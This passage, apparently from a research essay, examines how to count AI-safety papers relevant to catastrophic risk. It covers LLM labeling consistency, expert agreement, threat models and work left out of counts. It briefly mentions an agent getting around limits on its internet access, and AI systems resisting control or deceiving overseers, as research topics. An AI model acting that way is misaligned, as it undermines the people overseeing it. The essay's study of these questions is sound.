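| Gemini Flash, original | 15 | 49 |
| Gemini Flash, reworded | 39 | 529 |
| GPT-5, original | 37 | 188 |
| GPT-5-mini, original | 57 | 642 |
| Grok-4-fast, original | 31 | 159 |
| Grok-4-fast, reworded | 60 | 1,896 |

The number of papers flagged as relevant ranged from 64 to 1,956, and the correct number was 71. The lowest count was the closest, but 49 of those 64 papers were wrongly flagged, so even a nearly correct total doesn't show that the individual labels are right.

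These models date from 2025, and current ones may be more consistent, but the tradeoff will probably remain. Telling a model to keep doubtful papers, as in Silva's first pass, brings in more relevant papers but also more irrelevant ones. When relevant papers are rare, most of the papers kept can easily be irrelevant.

The models also gave confidence ratings, which were a poor guide to whether their labels were correct. Calibration was often worst in the settings that found the most relevant papers. A team that checks only low-confidence labels may therefore miss many errors.

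Having a second model review the first one's decisions made the confidence scores more reliable, but the models still missed papers. When Grok-4-fast reviewed GPT-5-mini's decisions, the pair found only 39 of the 71 papers, even under a rule that kept a paper if either model labeled it for inclusion. This is strange because GPT-5-mini had found 57 alone. Its decisions may have changed between runs.

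Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same prompt and the same files, each containing about 100 papers. The two runs disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 papers, including 29 of the 316 that qualified. The summary figures hid this disagreement because both runs found almost the same number of qualifying papers. Keeping every paper that either run kept would have raised recall from about 83% to about 87%.

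A count can be stable even when the list of papers behind it changes. This matters much more to a funder who wants the papers themselves than to someone measuring how fast a field is growing, for whom it matters little. It would also matter for a topic with very few papers, because a handful of changed labels could double or halve the count. Silva ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in their answers, and reported no repeat run with the same model. If 8% of decisions on the 8,374 candidates changed between runs, about 700 papers would be labeled differently, though the true rate could be higher or lower.

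Two approaches can make a model's labels more consistent. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each risk three times and kept only answers that appeared at least twice. Yamoah and colleagues trained a model that gave identical answers on every run. But repetition removes only random errors, not those a model makes every time because it misunderstands the definition.

Batch size makes a difference too. GPT-5.4 found 83% of the qualifying papers when given files of about 100 papers and 67% when given all 1,131 at once. Roytburg and Miller gave their model small batches of eight papers, all from the same conference, but didn't report whether it would have made the same decisions one paper at a time.

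Less formal projects can change several of these things at once. The forum post *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its author started with about 350 papers, gathered about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the ones it confidently classified as AI safety. Partway through, the author switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, so similar papers may have been treated differently depending on when Claude read them. The author also had Claude score each paper's novelty and applicability but had little confidence in the scores. The database is meant to help people find papers, so an occasional wrong label does little harm.

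### A test that would settle the question

None of these studies compares a language model with experts on relevance to catastrophic AI risk. A direct test would have experts label a sample of papers for catastrophic relevance without seeing any model's answers. Researchers would then measure the models' precision and recall against the experts' labels. The corpora and prompts mostly exist already, so the test would mainly require the experts' time.

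The experts would need a stated rule for labeling papers. Ideally they would apply two, one about the paper's subject, such as whether it studies a listed catastrophic threat or a defense against one, and one about how much the paper would reduce the risk. A model might do well under the first rule and badly under the second. The LessWrong team's remark doesn't distinguish between the two.

The sample would have to include papers on which the models agree, and many that they reject. In Silva's corpus, the experts could label all 28 papers on the narrow topics, a random sample of the other 2,154 safety papers, and a larger sample of the rejected ones. With a random 400 of the 2,154, researchers could estimate the relevant share to within about five percentage points. That is a margin of about 100 papers either way, which is still several times the 28. Among the rejected papers, they could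 sample more heavily from the reliability class and from papers that the model was unsure about, then weight the results to match the corpus. They would still need plenty of papers that the model had confidently rejected, because stated confidence can be unreliable.

The team should write the prompt without using the test papers. Otherwise, they could keep rewording it until the model labels those particular papers correctly. Several models should label the sample, each more than once and with at least two wordings of the same rule, to show how much of the error comes from the model, the wording and chance.

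The experts should first see only the title and abstract, as the models do, and later read some of the papers in full. If they often change their labels after reading the full text, the abstracts lack information needed to judge relevance, and a better model won't fix that. At least two experts should label each paper independently. If they agree with each other on 75% of papers, a model that agrees with each of them on 74% does about as well as another expert would.

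## Do expert coders agree?

Expert labels are a good reference standard only if other experts would have given roughly the same ones. Hardly anyone has checked whether experts agree on which papers are relevant to catastrophic AI risk.

### How one team of experts labeled papers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 review, *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, shows how experts label papers in practice. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams collected papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A paper had to meet three criteria:

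- It was on one of the companies' websites, or its first author listed one of them as an affiliation.
- It came out between January 2022 and July 2024.
- It was relevant to safe AI development. The team judged this from the title and abstract, and read the rest of the paper if they were unsure.

The team searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to find arXiv papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then read the results and decided which papers to keep. They put each paper in whichever of 11 categories fit it best, even if it was relevant to several.

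The team's accounts of how GPT-4o helped with the sorting differ slightly. According to the report, they used a language model to check their categories and changed some as a result. In an online discussion, Delaney said that GPT-4o assigned categories, which the team then reviewed and changed where necessary. The order could matter, because people who see a suggested label first may be inclined to accept it. In the methods section, the team doesn't report how often they overruled the model, or how often two of them would have independently made the same decision.

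The review's count also changed, because faulty code had wrongly excluded some arXiv papers from the first version, not because experts disagreed. The Institute's web page for the review gives 61 papers in eight categories, while the report, as corrected on September 25, 2024, has 80 in nine. Even without any misjudged papers, the first count was almost a quarter too low.

A Google DeepMind researcher thought the data were still incomplete. Commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the review, the researcher estimated that the review had missed about half of the company's output on mechanistic interpretability. The researcher listed three missing papers and two missing blog posts, which were of a similar standard to Anthropic posts the review had included. Two more papers would count under a broad definition, which the researcher considered fair because the review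 had defined its largest category, on human feedback, very broadly.

Delaney replied that neither search had found most of these papers. He agreed that this was a limitation but declined to add them because doing so would be somewhat ad hoc and would treat the companies inconsistently. As for the blog posts, the team had let each company decide what counted as a paper, and Anthropic's website had listed its posts as papers.

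The researcher also objected to two papers that GPT-4o had labeled as interpretability. The team had already moved both, one to "safety by design" and the other to human feedback.

This exchange is a good reason to distrust the review's count for DeepMind. But it was mostly about which papers the searches found, so it is little evidence of whether another expert would have labeled the same papers the same way.

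### How often people agree

No study seems to have reported how often experts agree when they independently label the same papers for relevance to catastrophic AI risk. Agreement figures from reviews of AI safety grants don't seem to be public either. The closest evidence is about broader labels, and includes the 75% agreement on ETO's safety labels and Shackelford and colleagues' crowd-sourced judgments on catastrophic risks of every kind.

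Surveys provide some evidence about whole areas of research. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts rated areas they knew from a list of 105. They used a five-point scale to say how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI.

Seven experts rated multi-agent security, which concerns threats to groups of interacting AI systems. Their mean rating was 4.57 and the variance was 0.29, which is only possible if four of them chose 5 and three chose 4. Seven also rated feature and circuit analysis, a branch of mechanistic interpretability. The mean was 3.43 and the variance 2.95, and only two sets of ratings fit those figures:

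- 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1
- 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1

In both sets, most experts agreed that the research would significantly reduce the risk, at least two disagreed, and none were neutral. The groups were tiny, and only about one in ten invited researchers took part. Still, two well-qualified people could easily give a paper on circuits opposite labels under a rule based on the paper's expected effect.

Peer review at NeurIPS offers a better-measured comparison. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes a 2014 experiment in which the organizers sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. They split the reviewers at random and divided the more senior area chairs by hand so that both committees had the right expertise. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the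 Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports 23.0% disagreement in a similar experiment in 2021.

Agreement on about three quarters of papers is only modestly better than chance. Two committees accepting papers at random at the 2021 rate of 22.7% would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.35 for 2021 and 0.31 for 2014.

Kappa can also be turned into a statement about lists of papers. If two labelers each flag a share *p* of the papers, then

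share of one labeler's papers that the other rejects = (1 − κ) × (1 − *p*)

For 2021, this is about 0.65 × 0.77, or 50%, so each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The share is higher for a rare label, because 1 − *p* is then close to 1. If two experts each gave a label to 3% of papers and had a kappa of 0.35, each would reject 63% of the other's list, although their totals would be the same.

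NeurIPS committees judge quality, not relevance to catastrophe, and have to reject most papers. Their task is more like judging a paper's expected effect on risk than identifying its subject. Three other studies suggest that labeling a paper's subject might be easier. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), 32 trained annotators classified papers on protecting AI systems that look up documents before they answer. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people sorted software engineering papers using their titles and abstracts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists judged individual criticisms from peer reviews.

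| What people judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What a paper on protection measured | 89.8% | 0.87 |
| A software paper's general approach (3 options) | 86.4% | 0.68 |
| The problem a software paper studied (22 options) | 65.9% | 0.62 |
| Whether a reviewer's criticism was correct | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant the criticism was (3 levels) | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Whether NeurIPS should accept a paper (2021) | 77.0% | about 0.35 |

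The low kappa for correctness is misleading, because roughly nine in ten judgments fell into the same category. AC1 was 0.82 for correctness but only 0.44 for significance. The 0.82 may be too high, because the researchers assumed two annotators had agreed whenever their log recorded no disagreement. Even so, people seem to agree more about what a paper does than about how much something matters.

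Even subject labels can be difficult. In *When AI Meets Science* (2026), coders agreed only 75.4% of the time on whether a method mentioned in an abstract was AI. The coders came from engineering, social science and the life sciences, and the study suggests that their different backgrounds may have contributed to the disagreement.

### Careless reading

Some disagreements come from simple mistakes. A coder skimming an abstract might think "model organisms" meant fruit flies, not misbehaving AI models, and reject the paper. The coder would change the label if shown a sentence that made the meaning clear.

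The remedy is a second coder, who must work independently. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, neither coder could see the other's decisions or the labels already given to the wider set of papers. A qualifying test also helps. *Protection Is Not One Event* required each annotator to score at least 95% on 100 practice items before starting.

Coders' mistakes are easier to find when they write down their reasons. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) has a codebook for scoring alignment papers against eight principles, and coders must briefly justify every score. A second person rescores only some of the papers, which is enough to estimate how often coders make mistakes, but not to correct the scores of papers that only one person has read.

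### A vague codebook

Two careful readers can still disagree on questions the codebook doesn't settle, such as how much harm counts as a catastrophe. CSER sets its threshold at about 10 million deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses more than one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and O'Brien and colleagues' threshold for "severe harm" is more than 100 deaths or $10 billion. Coders who aren't given a threshold will each supply their own, and may not realize that their thresholds differ.

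Breaking a vague question into parts can make experts agree much more. *SciHazard* (2026) had three experts with PhDs rate 173 risky scientific queries and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Alpha was 0.57 for one overall harmfulness score, but 0.81 for "executability" and 0.77 for "net-new risk", which the study defined separately. A codebook for catastrophic relevance could ask which threat a paper addresses, whether its results bear directly on that threat, and what else would have to happen before those results made a difference.

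The usual way to improve a codebook is to label a batch of papers, write a rule for each kind of dispute and try again. The second batch should contain new papers, because coders may remember what they decided about the old ones. Even with these rules, coders will need some judgment. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) compares assessing papers to grading essays, where the criteria may be explicit but applying them together to a particular case takes skill.

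A default rule can settle the remaining unclear cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* tells coders to give the lower score unless the paper explicitly justifies the higher one. In the first pass, Silva instead told the model to keep doubtful papers. Either default makes labels more consistent, but the count of relevant papers will be lower under the first than under the second.

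Another round won't help if the definition is still incomplete. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. One of the 24 risks was harm to the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale didn't cover harm to AI systems. The organizers told experts to adapt the column on human rights, which the experts found difficult. When asked who was responsible for addressing the risk, they disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people. The organizers still left this risk out of the main charts after three rounds.

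### Different beliefs about how a catastrophe would happen

Two coders who read carefully and share a precise codebook may still disagree because they have different *threat models*, or views of what would cause a catastrophe and how. For example, one may expect terrorists to use AI to make a weapon, while the other expects an AI system to escape human control.

Experts' threat models vary widely. In the Delphi study, each expert could choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared on only 26.8% of their lists, and power centralization came second with 23.5%. The experts also differed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were. According to the study, the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

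*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two broad camps: those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Some of this disagreement may reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. A short briefing might help coders who don't know the idea see why a paper on it matters.

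But many disagreements persist among people who understand each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

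The two groups also found different kinds of evidence persuasive. The worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The skeptics generally doubted such arguments but said they would change their minds if tests showed that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A skeptic might therefore label a test of those capabilities as relevant and a theorem about AI goals as irrelevant, while a worried coder might label both as relevant.

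These disputes are more about facts than values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed arguments about AI risk from a popular podcast and concluded that the two sides differed mostly in their forecasts and their ideas about cause and effect. Evidence could in principle settle such disputes, but a team that needs its labels this year can't wait for it.

A codebook can hide the disagreement between experts. If it lists biological weapons and loss of control as threats and counts every paper on either as relevant, coders can apply it whatever they believe, but the labels depend on the threat model of whoever wrote the list. Silva says of the study's two models, "Where two models disagree, one of them is wrong." That's reasonable when the definitions determine the answer. But if coders must judge what would reduce the risk, two experts can disagree even when both apply the codebook correctly.

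### Five papers and two threat models

This example is invented, but the papers in it are real and all appear in O'Brien and colleagues' bibliography. The codebook says to count a paper if its results would help people foresee, prevent or limit a catastrophe caused by AI. Coder A expects people to use AI to make a biological weapon, while Coder B expects a highly capable AI system to pursue goals that nobody intended.

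| Paper | Coder A (misuse) | Coder B (loss of control) |
|---|---|---|
| *Toy Models of Superposition*, on how small neural networks store many concepts at once | No. It wouldn't stop a terrorist. | Yes. It could help people find hidden goals. |
| *Self-Destructing Models*, on making models harder to adapt for harmful uses | Yes. It makes a weapon harder to build. | No. The danger is the AI system itself, not people who adapt it. |
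| *LAB-Bench*, a test of how well language models do biology research | Yes. It indicates how much help a weapon-maker could get. | No. Skill at biology doesn't show what a system will try to do. |
| *Agent Incentives*, a theory of what AI agents have reason to influence | No. The attacker's goals are the problem. | Yes. It could predict when a system would resist control. |
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* | Yes. An attacker could hand over more of the work. | Yes. A system needs this ability to act alone for long. |

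The two coders agree on only one of the five papers, but each counts three, so comparing only their totals would show perfect agreement. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.20 − 0.52) / 0.48, or −0.67, far worse than chance. The papers were chosen to divide the coders, so real samples wouldn't look this bad. But the first, second and fourth papers seem to belong to areas among the ten with the most disagreement in O'Brien and colleagues' survey.

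Neither coder has misread anything. Adding a third coder and taking a majority vote wouldn't help, because the result would match A's list or B's depending on whose threat model the third coder shared. The published total would be three in both cases, so readers couldn't tell that the choice of third coder had determined which papers were counted.

It would be better to ask both coders to label every paper twice, once for each threat model: misuse and loss of control. Each time, they would judge whether the paper would help if a catastrophe happened in that way, which they can do without thinking it likely. The study could then report three papers as relevant to misuse, three to loss of control, one to both and five to at least one. A funder worried about biological weapons could use only the misuse list.

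If coders using the same threat model still disagreed about a paper, the team could look for a misreading or a gap in the codebook. If any disagreements remained, the team could publish each coder's labels and give the number of relevant papers as a range.

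## Forum posts, lab blogs and unpublished work left out of the count

Experts can label only the documents they are given. Silva and the LessWrong dataset cover only papers accepted by conferences. The figures on ETO's *AI safety* page come from records of scholarly publications in Web of Science and other sources. But researchers also post work on catastrophic AI risk on forums and company blogs, and some never release their work. The team behind the LessWrong dataset acknowledges that conferences miss a large part of safety research, and recommends reading its figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not as a survey of the whole field.

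If the missing work were much like the papers that were counted, the totals would be too low but the shares would be about right. If it were more likely to concern catastrophe, the shares would be too low as well.

### Why studies leave these sources out

A conference publishes a fixed list of papers, each with a title and an abstract. People edit and delete forum posts, so the results depend on the day someone collects them. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, analyzed posts they had collected in March 2022 but released a version of the dataset from June. Many of the posts had no abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead. A labeler who did the same would be comparing summaries of papers with introductions to posts.

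Posts can appear without review. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one participant argued that the people who judge blog posts often lack expertise and can't tell true claims from ones that merely sound convincing. The same participant accepted that peer review doesn't suit fields that aren't well established or points too small to write up academically. Research on AI systems that don't exist yet may have both problems, so requiring peer review could exclude a lot of it.

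Posts also tend to be smaller than papers. A post might contain one objection to someone else's argument, while a paper might report a year of experiments. Kirchner and colleagues found that one person or a small team writes most posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated forum for alignment research, while some arXiv papers have more than 60 authors. Counting each document as one unit ignores this difference.

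Finally, the same research can appear several times, for example as a post, then a preprint, then a conference paper. A study that includes all three sources would count it three times unless somebody matched the versions. Dating the research can be difficult even when a study counts only papers. Riedel and Deibel's TAI safety database dates a preprint by its first appearance, but changes the date when a journal or conference publishes it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, had been available since at least 2017 but moved to 2020 under this rule.

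### Posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong

Kirchner and colleagues tried to collect alignment research wherever it appeared:

| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries of other work | 420 |
| Manuscripts not on arXiv | 372 |
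| Books | 23 |

The arXiv papers make up 12% of these 6,062 items. An arXiv-only study would miss less than this suggests, because the newsletter summarizes other people's work and many blog posts also appear on the forum. The team also collected about 28,000 posts from LessWrong, a larger forum that covers many subjects, but used them as a baseline. An alignment post that appeared only on LessWrong therefore didn't count as alignment research.

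For most of their analysis, they used only 2,845 items from the Alignment Forum and arXiv, about three quarters of which were forum posts. The number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019 while the number of posts kept rising, so they suspected that they had missed recent papers and trained a classifier to find more.

The team trained the classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other arXiv papers that the alignment papers cited, using a numerical summary of each title and abstract. On papers it hadn't seen, the classifier had an AUC of 0.75, meaning that it would score a random alignment paper above a random paper of the other kind three times out of four. Chance would give an AUC of 0.5. The classifier must have misclassified many papers, though the team calls its performance good. It was much better at telling alignment papers from papers on quantum physics.

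The team then ran the classifier on arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept the 4,621 papers that scored above 75%. Adding them reduces the forum's share from 75% to about 30%. Estimates of how much alignment research an arXiv-only study misses could therefore differ widely, depending on whether they use the original list or include the classifier's additions. The team chose the cutoff by looking at the scores of forum posts and inspecting individual papers, and did not report its precision.

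With the new papers included, alignment research on arXiv grew as fast as posts on the forum. This may help explain why technical papers from safety organizations in Riedel and Deibel's database fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while web items rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel considered missing papers, the pandemic and a move from papers to blog posts as explanations. Missing papers now seem the most likely cause, because Kirchner and colleagues had built their arXiv collection on Riedel and Deibel's, so the two collections probably lacked mostly the same papers. But the classifier is weak evidence about growth. If it wrongly accepted a constant share of arXiv's AI papers, the number of errors would have risen as arXiv's AI section grew.

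Whether Riedel and Deibel's numbers show a rise or a fall depends on how much a post is worth. If *w* is the value of a web item as a fraction of a paper, output was the same in both years when

73 + 125*w* = 50 + 161*w*

which gives *w* = 23/36, or about 0.64. At any lower value, output fell. With papers from all organizations (92 and 82), the break-even value is only 0.28. Riedel and Deibel themselves didn't put much weight on the web items, because they had collected them haphazardly.

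### Whether the missing posts are different

Kirchner and colleagues also grouped the posts and papers into five clusters by text similarity. Research on the foundations of alignment, human values and AI governance tended to appear on the forum, while research on training agents and language models tended to be on arXiv. Leaving out the forum therefore removes more theory and governance than applied work. Conferences don't make up for this, since the LessWrong dataset has only 27 papers on agent foundations in eight years.

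The foundations cluster was the largest, with 988 items, but a few people wrote much of it. The five most prolific authors have 444 items if co-written ones are counted once for each author, so they wrote at most 45% of the cluster. One of them has 154. The number of posts therefore reflects how a few people like to work more than how many researchers study the subject.

The labeling rule determines how much research on catastrophic risk is lost by leaving out this work. A rule based on researchers' motivation would probably include most of it, because few people would write about the goals of superintelligent systems without worrying about them. A narrow subject rule that lists biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception and control would exclude much of the theory, so leaving out the forum might raise the share of work labeled relevant. Labelers would disagree under a rule based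 on expected effect, because some experts doubt that this kind of theory will ever help.

Kirchner and colleagues thought their own analysis was unlikely to be strongly biased, because people often cross-post or announce blog posts and reports on the Alignment Forum. This is a reasonable defense of using the forum in place of the blogs, but it doesn't apply to a study that uses neither.

### Blogs and papers from AI companies

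Companies choose what to post on their websites, and their practices differ. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index. A Gemini model estimated from the titles alone the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how its share of safety research had changed.

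The biggest surprise was that Anthropic's share was clearly falling, while OpenAI's was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly. Finke suggested that Anthropic's safety research might not have shrunk, because the people working on products such as Claude Code might just have started posting more.

A commenter on the study's forum version offered another explanation, pointing out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program hadn't searched. The omission mostly leaves out safety research, since a blog about alignment will have few posts on anything else. If Anthropic came to use the blog more over time, safety research would make up a falling share of the main site even if the company was doing more of it. Finke agreed that the study needed a second version.

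A better labeler wouldn't have fixed this, because the missing posts weren't in the corpus. Reading only titles caused a separate problem, because a title, unlike an abstract, may give no idea whether a paper on "monitoring" is about catching a deceptive AI system or keeping a server running. Finke was also measuring safety in general, so even perfect labels wouldn't have shown how much of the work concerned catastrophic risk.

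Another commenter argued that no public data could answer Finke's question, because the important figure is the share of work on frontier language models that goes to safety, and companies publish little of their work on those models. DeepMind also publishes a lot of research on other sciences, which makes its safety share look smaller. Finke had expected successful results to appear after about six months, but the commenter replied that companies rarely share research that would improve frontier models, though many still publish commercially useful safety work.

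If so, a company's published safety share could be much too high. Suppose a company finishes 100 projects, 20 of them on safety, and publishes 12 of the safety projects and 16 of the others. Safety then makes up 43% of its publications but only 20% of its research. A study that reports the number of catastrophe-relevant papers, rather than their share, avoids this error but still misses the eight unpublished safety projects.

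Finke's three sources weren't equivalent either. A paper on DeepMind's index is less notable than a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seemed to have a higher bar for posts than Anthropic did. Finke thinks the study's biggest fault is that it treated all these papers and posts as the same unit.

### System cards and incident reports

Developers often release a system card with a new AI model to describe how they tested it and what safeguards they added. Some of these tests check for abilities directly relevant to catastrophic risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or carrying out long tasks without supervision. The developer may never publish these tests in a paper. A corpus of conference papers could therefore include an academic test of an older model's knowledge of viruses and leave out a more thorough test of a newer model.

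Under a narrow subject rule, the count probably loses the most by leaving out tests of dangerous capabilities. These tests are on almost every list of relevant topics, while theory posted on forums would often fail such a rule anyway.

System cards are hard to count. One card can describe many tests, so a labeler could treat it as one document or as a dozen studies. The next model's card may repeat the same tests with new results. A labeler should count these repeats to measure how much the developer monitors its models, but not to measure how many new methods exist. Much of a card may also cover ordinary matters such as accuracy or bias, so labeling the whole document as relevant would overstate the amount of work on catastrophic risk.

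The date on which a study collects documents can also cause errors. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 UK lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges over a delayed safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A study that collected documents on the day of a model's release could miss a delayed safety report and wrongly conclude that the developer had published nothing.

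Incident reports describe what went wrong when people used or tested an AI system, such as how an agent got around the limits on its internet access. Such an event may be better evidence about loss of control than an experiment designed to imitate it. But many incident reports don't look like research. They may have no hypothesis, comparison or abstract, and a labeler following ETO's instructions, which are for research articles, might not know how to label them. A codebook could count reports that analyze why a potentially catastrophic failure happened or how to prevent another, and leave out brief notices that only announce an incident.

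### Work that researchers choose not to publish

MIRI provides the clearest example of a policy against publishing. The nonprofit announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organization unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI had several reasons for leaving work unpublished. It was in a hurry, and explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders took time. Its researchers were trying to make confused concepts precise enough to reason about, and they knew of no AI venue that welcomed papers whose main result was clearer concepts. They also worried that their ideas might help people build more powerful AI.

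MIRI explained this last worry with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors in a calculation, makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster, so publishing a similar idea about alignment would be safe. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. An idea about alignment might turn out to be like that, and it could take years to find out. Some researchers had avoided promising thoughts because they hadn't yet worked out whether the results would be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in meetings where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the room.

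A policy of keeping research private removes dual-use work from the public record first, because researchers have most reason to withhold the results that seem most powerful. The published papers may therefore understate how powerful the research is as a whole. The effect was visible in the TAI database, where the only MIRI entries for 2020 were some blog posts and papers that had appeared as preprints years earlier.

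The policy still allowed some publication. A researcher with MIRI funding reported publishing nearly everything except early ideas, and one MIRI employee later wrote that people may overestimate how much the organization withheld out of fear of speeding up AI. The unpublished research may also have been less useful than hoped. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes an earlier judgment that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". By the time of the update, MIRI had prioritized policy and communications over research, and it planned to communicate its results better.

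Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy as well. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the newspaper, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company also introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026).

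A count misses an embargoed paper only until it is published, but it misses a refused paper permanently. If a company began delaying all its papers by six months, its output would seem to halve in the first year and then recover. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing its own models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Some of that could be safety research, because red-teamers look for weaknesses in models. But being bad at arithmetic is also a weakness, so the report doesn't establish that DeepMind withheld research on catastrophic risk.

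The evidence from 2026 is weaker. In January, Finke wrote that safety researchers at DeepMind seemed to be finding it harder to get resources or permission to publish, but this came from personal acquaintances. In August, Fortune reported that researchers at Zeki, which had studied where AI talent was moving, thought the tighter rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to do research.

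### What outsiders can infer

Staff numbers give some idea of how much research might be missing. If an organization employs 30 safety researchers and publishes two papers a year, it is probably doing work that outsiders can't see. But outsiders can't label that work by subject from a headcount, because the researchers might be running tests for the next system card, advising product teams or pursuing ideas that failed.

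The headcounts are rough too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* guesses what share of the staff at each non-technical organization worked on AI safety, and acknowledges that some guesses might be too high. A commenter asked why that list included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI, which also have governance teams. Researchers also move between companies. Of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, according to the Zeki figures in Fortune. Any papers they publish next will carry a different affiliation, so a fall in one company's output may only mean that its researchers now work elsewhere.

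Companies' own disclosures are better evidence of their unpublished work. A system card can show that a developer tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, and it may give the result, but it doesn't show how many other tests the developer ran and left out. Outside evaluators can partly check these disclosures by describing what they tested and how much access they had, though they can't vouch for experiments they didn't see.

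None of this evidence is enough to count the relevant papers among unpublished work. A labeler needs at least a title and a description, and estimating output from staff numbers and a typical number of papers per person would mean counting documents that may not exist. It is more honest to list the organizations known to be active and leave their unpublished output blank. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* does something similar by naming organizations that had no known public technical output that year but were active in other ways.

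### How much the forum could change a share

Posts are public, so their effect is easier to bound. This example starts from the LessWrong dataset, where 101 of the 2,328 conference papers on safety, or 4.3%, are on the four topics most plainly about catastrophe. It then adds the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts that Kirchner and colleagues collected, and assumes that:

- all the posts are about AI safety;
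- none of them repeats a conference paper;
- each post is worth a fraction *w* of a paper;
- a share *r* of the posts is catastrophe-relevant.

The combined share is then

(101 + *w* × *r* × 2,138) / (2,328 + *w* × 2,138)

| Value of a post | No posts relevant | 10% relevant | 50% relevant | All relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (conference papers only) | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 4.8% | 8.2% | 12.4% |
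| 0.25 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 12.9% | 22.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 18.7% | 34.4% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.0% | 26.2% | 50.1% |

The share could be anywhere from 2.3% to 50.1%. The real range may be wider, because the posts date from before April 2022 while the papers run to 2026. The example leaves out more than four years of later forum posts, as well as company blogs and system cards.

The weight *w* given to each post matters only if the share of relevant work differs between posts and papers. If 4.3% of posts were relevant, the combined share would stay at 4.3% whatever the weight. Researchers who want to know whether a conference-only share is biased should therefore estimate *r*, the share of posts that are relevant, first. A random sample of 200 posts, labeled under the same rule as the papers, would estimate *r* to within about seven percentage points. Choosing *w* is harder, because no measurement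 can establish how many posts should count as one paper.

Removing duplicates would probably change the share in the bottom row only slightly. If one post in ten repeated a conference paper and half of all posts were relevant, the share would fall from 26.2% to 25.0%. Duplicates could matter much more for a small topic, where three versions of the same study might make up most of the literature.

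### Building a better corpus

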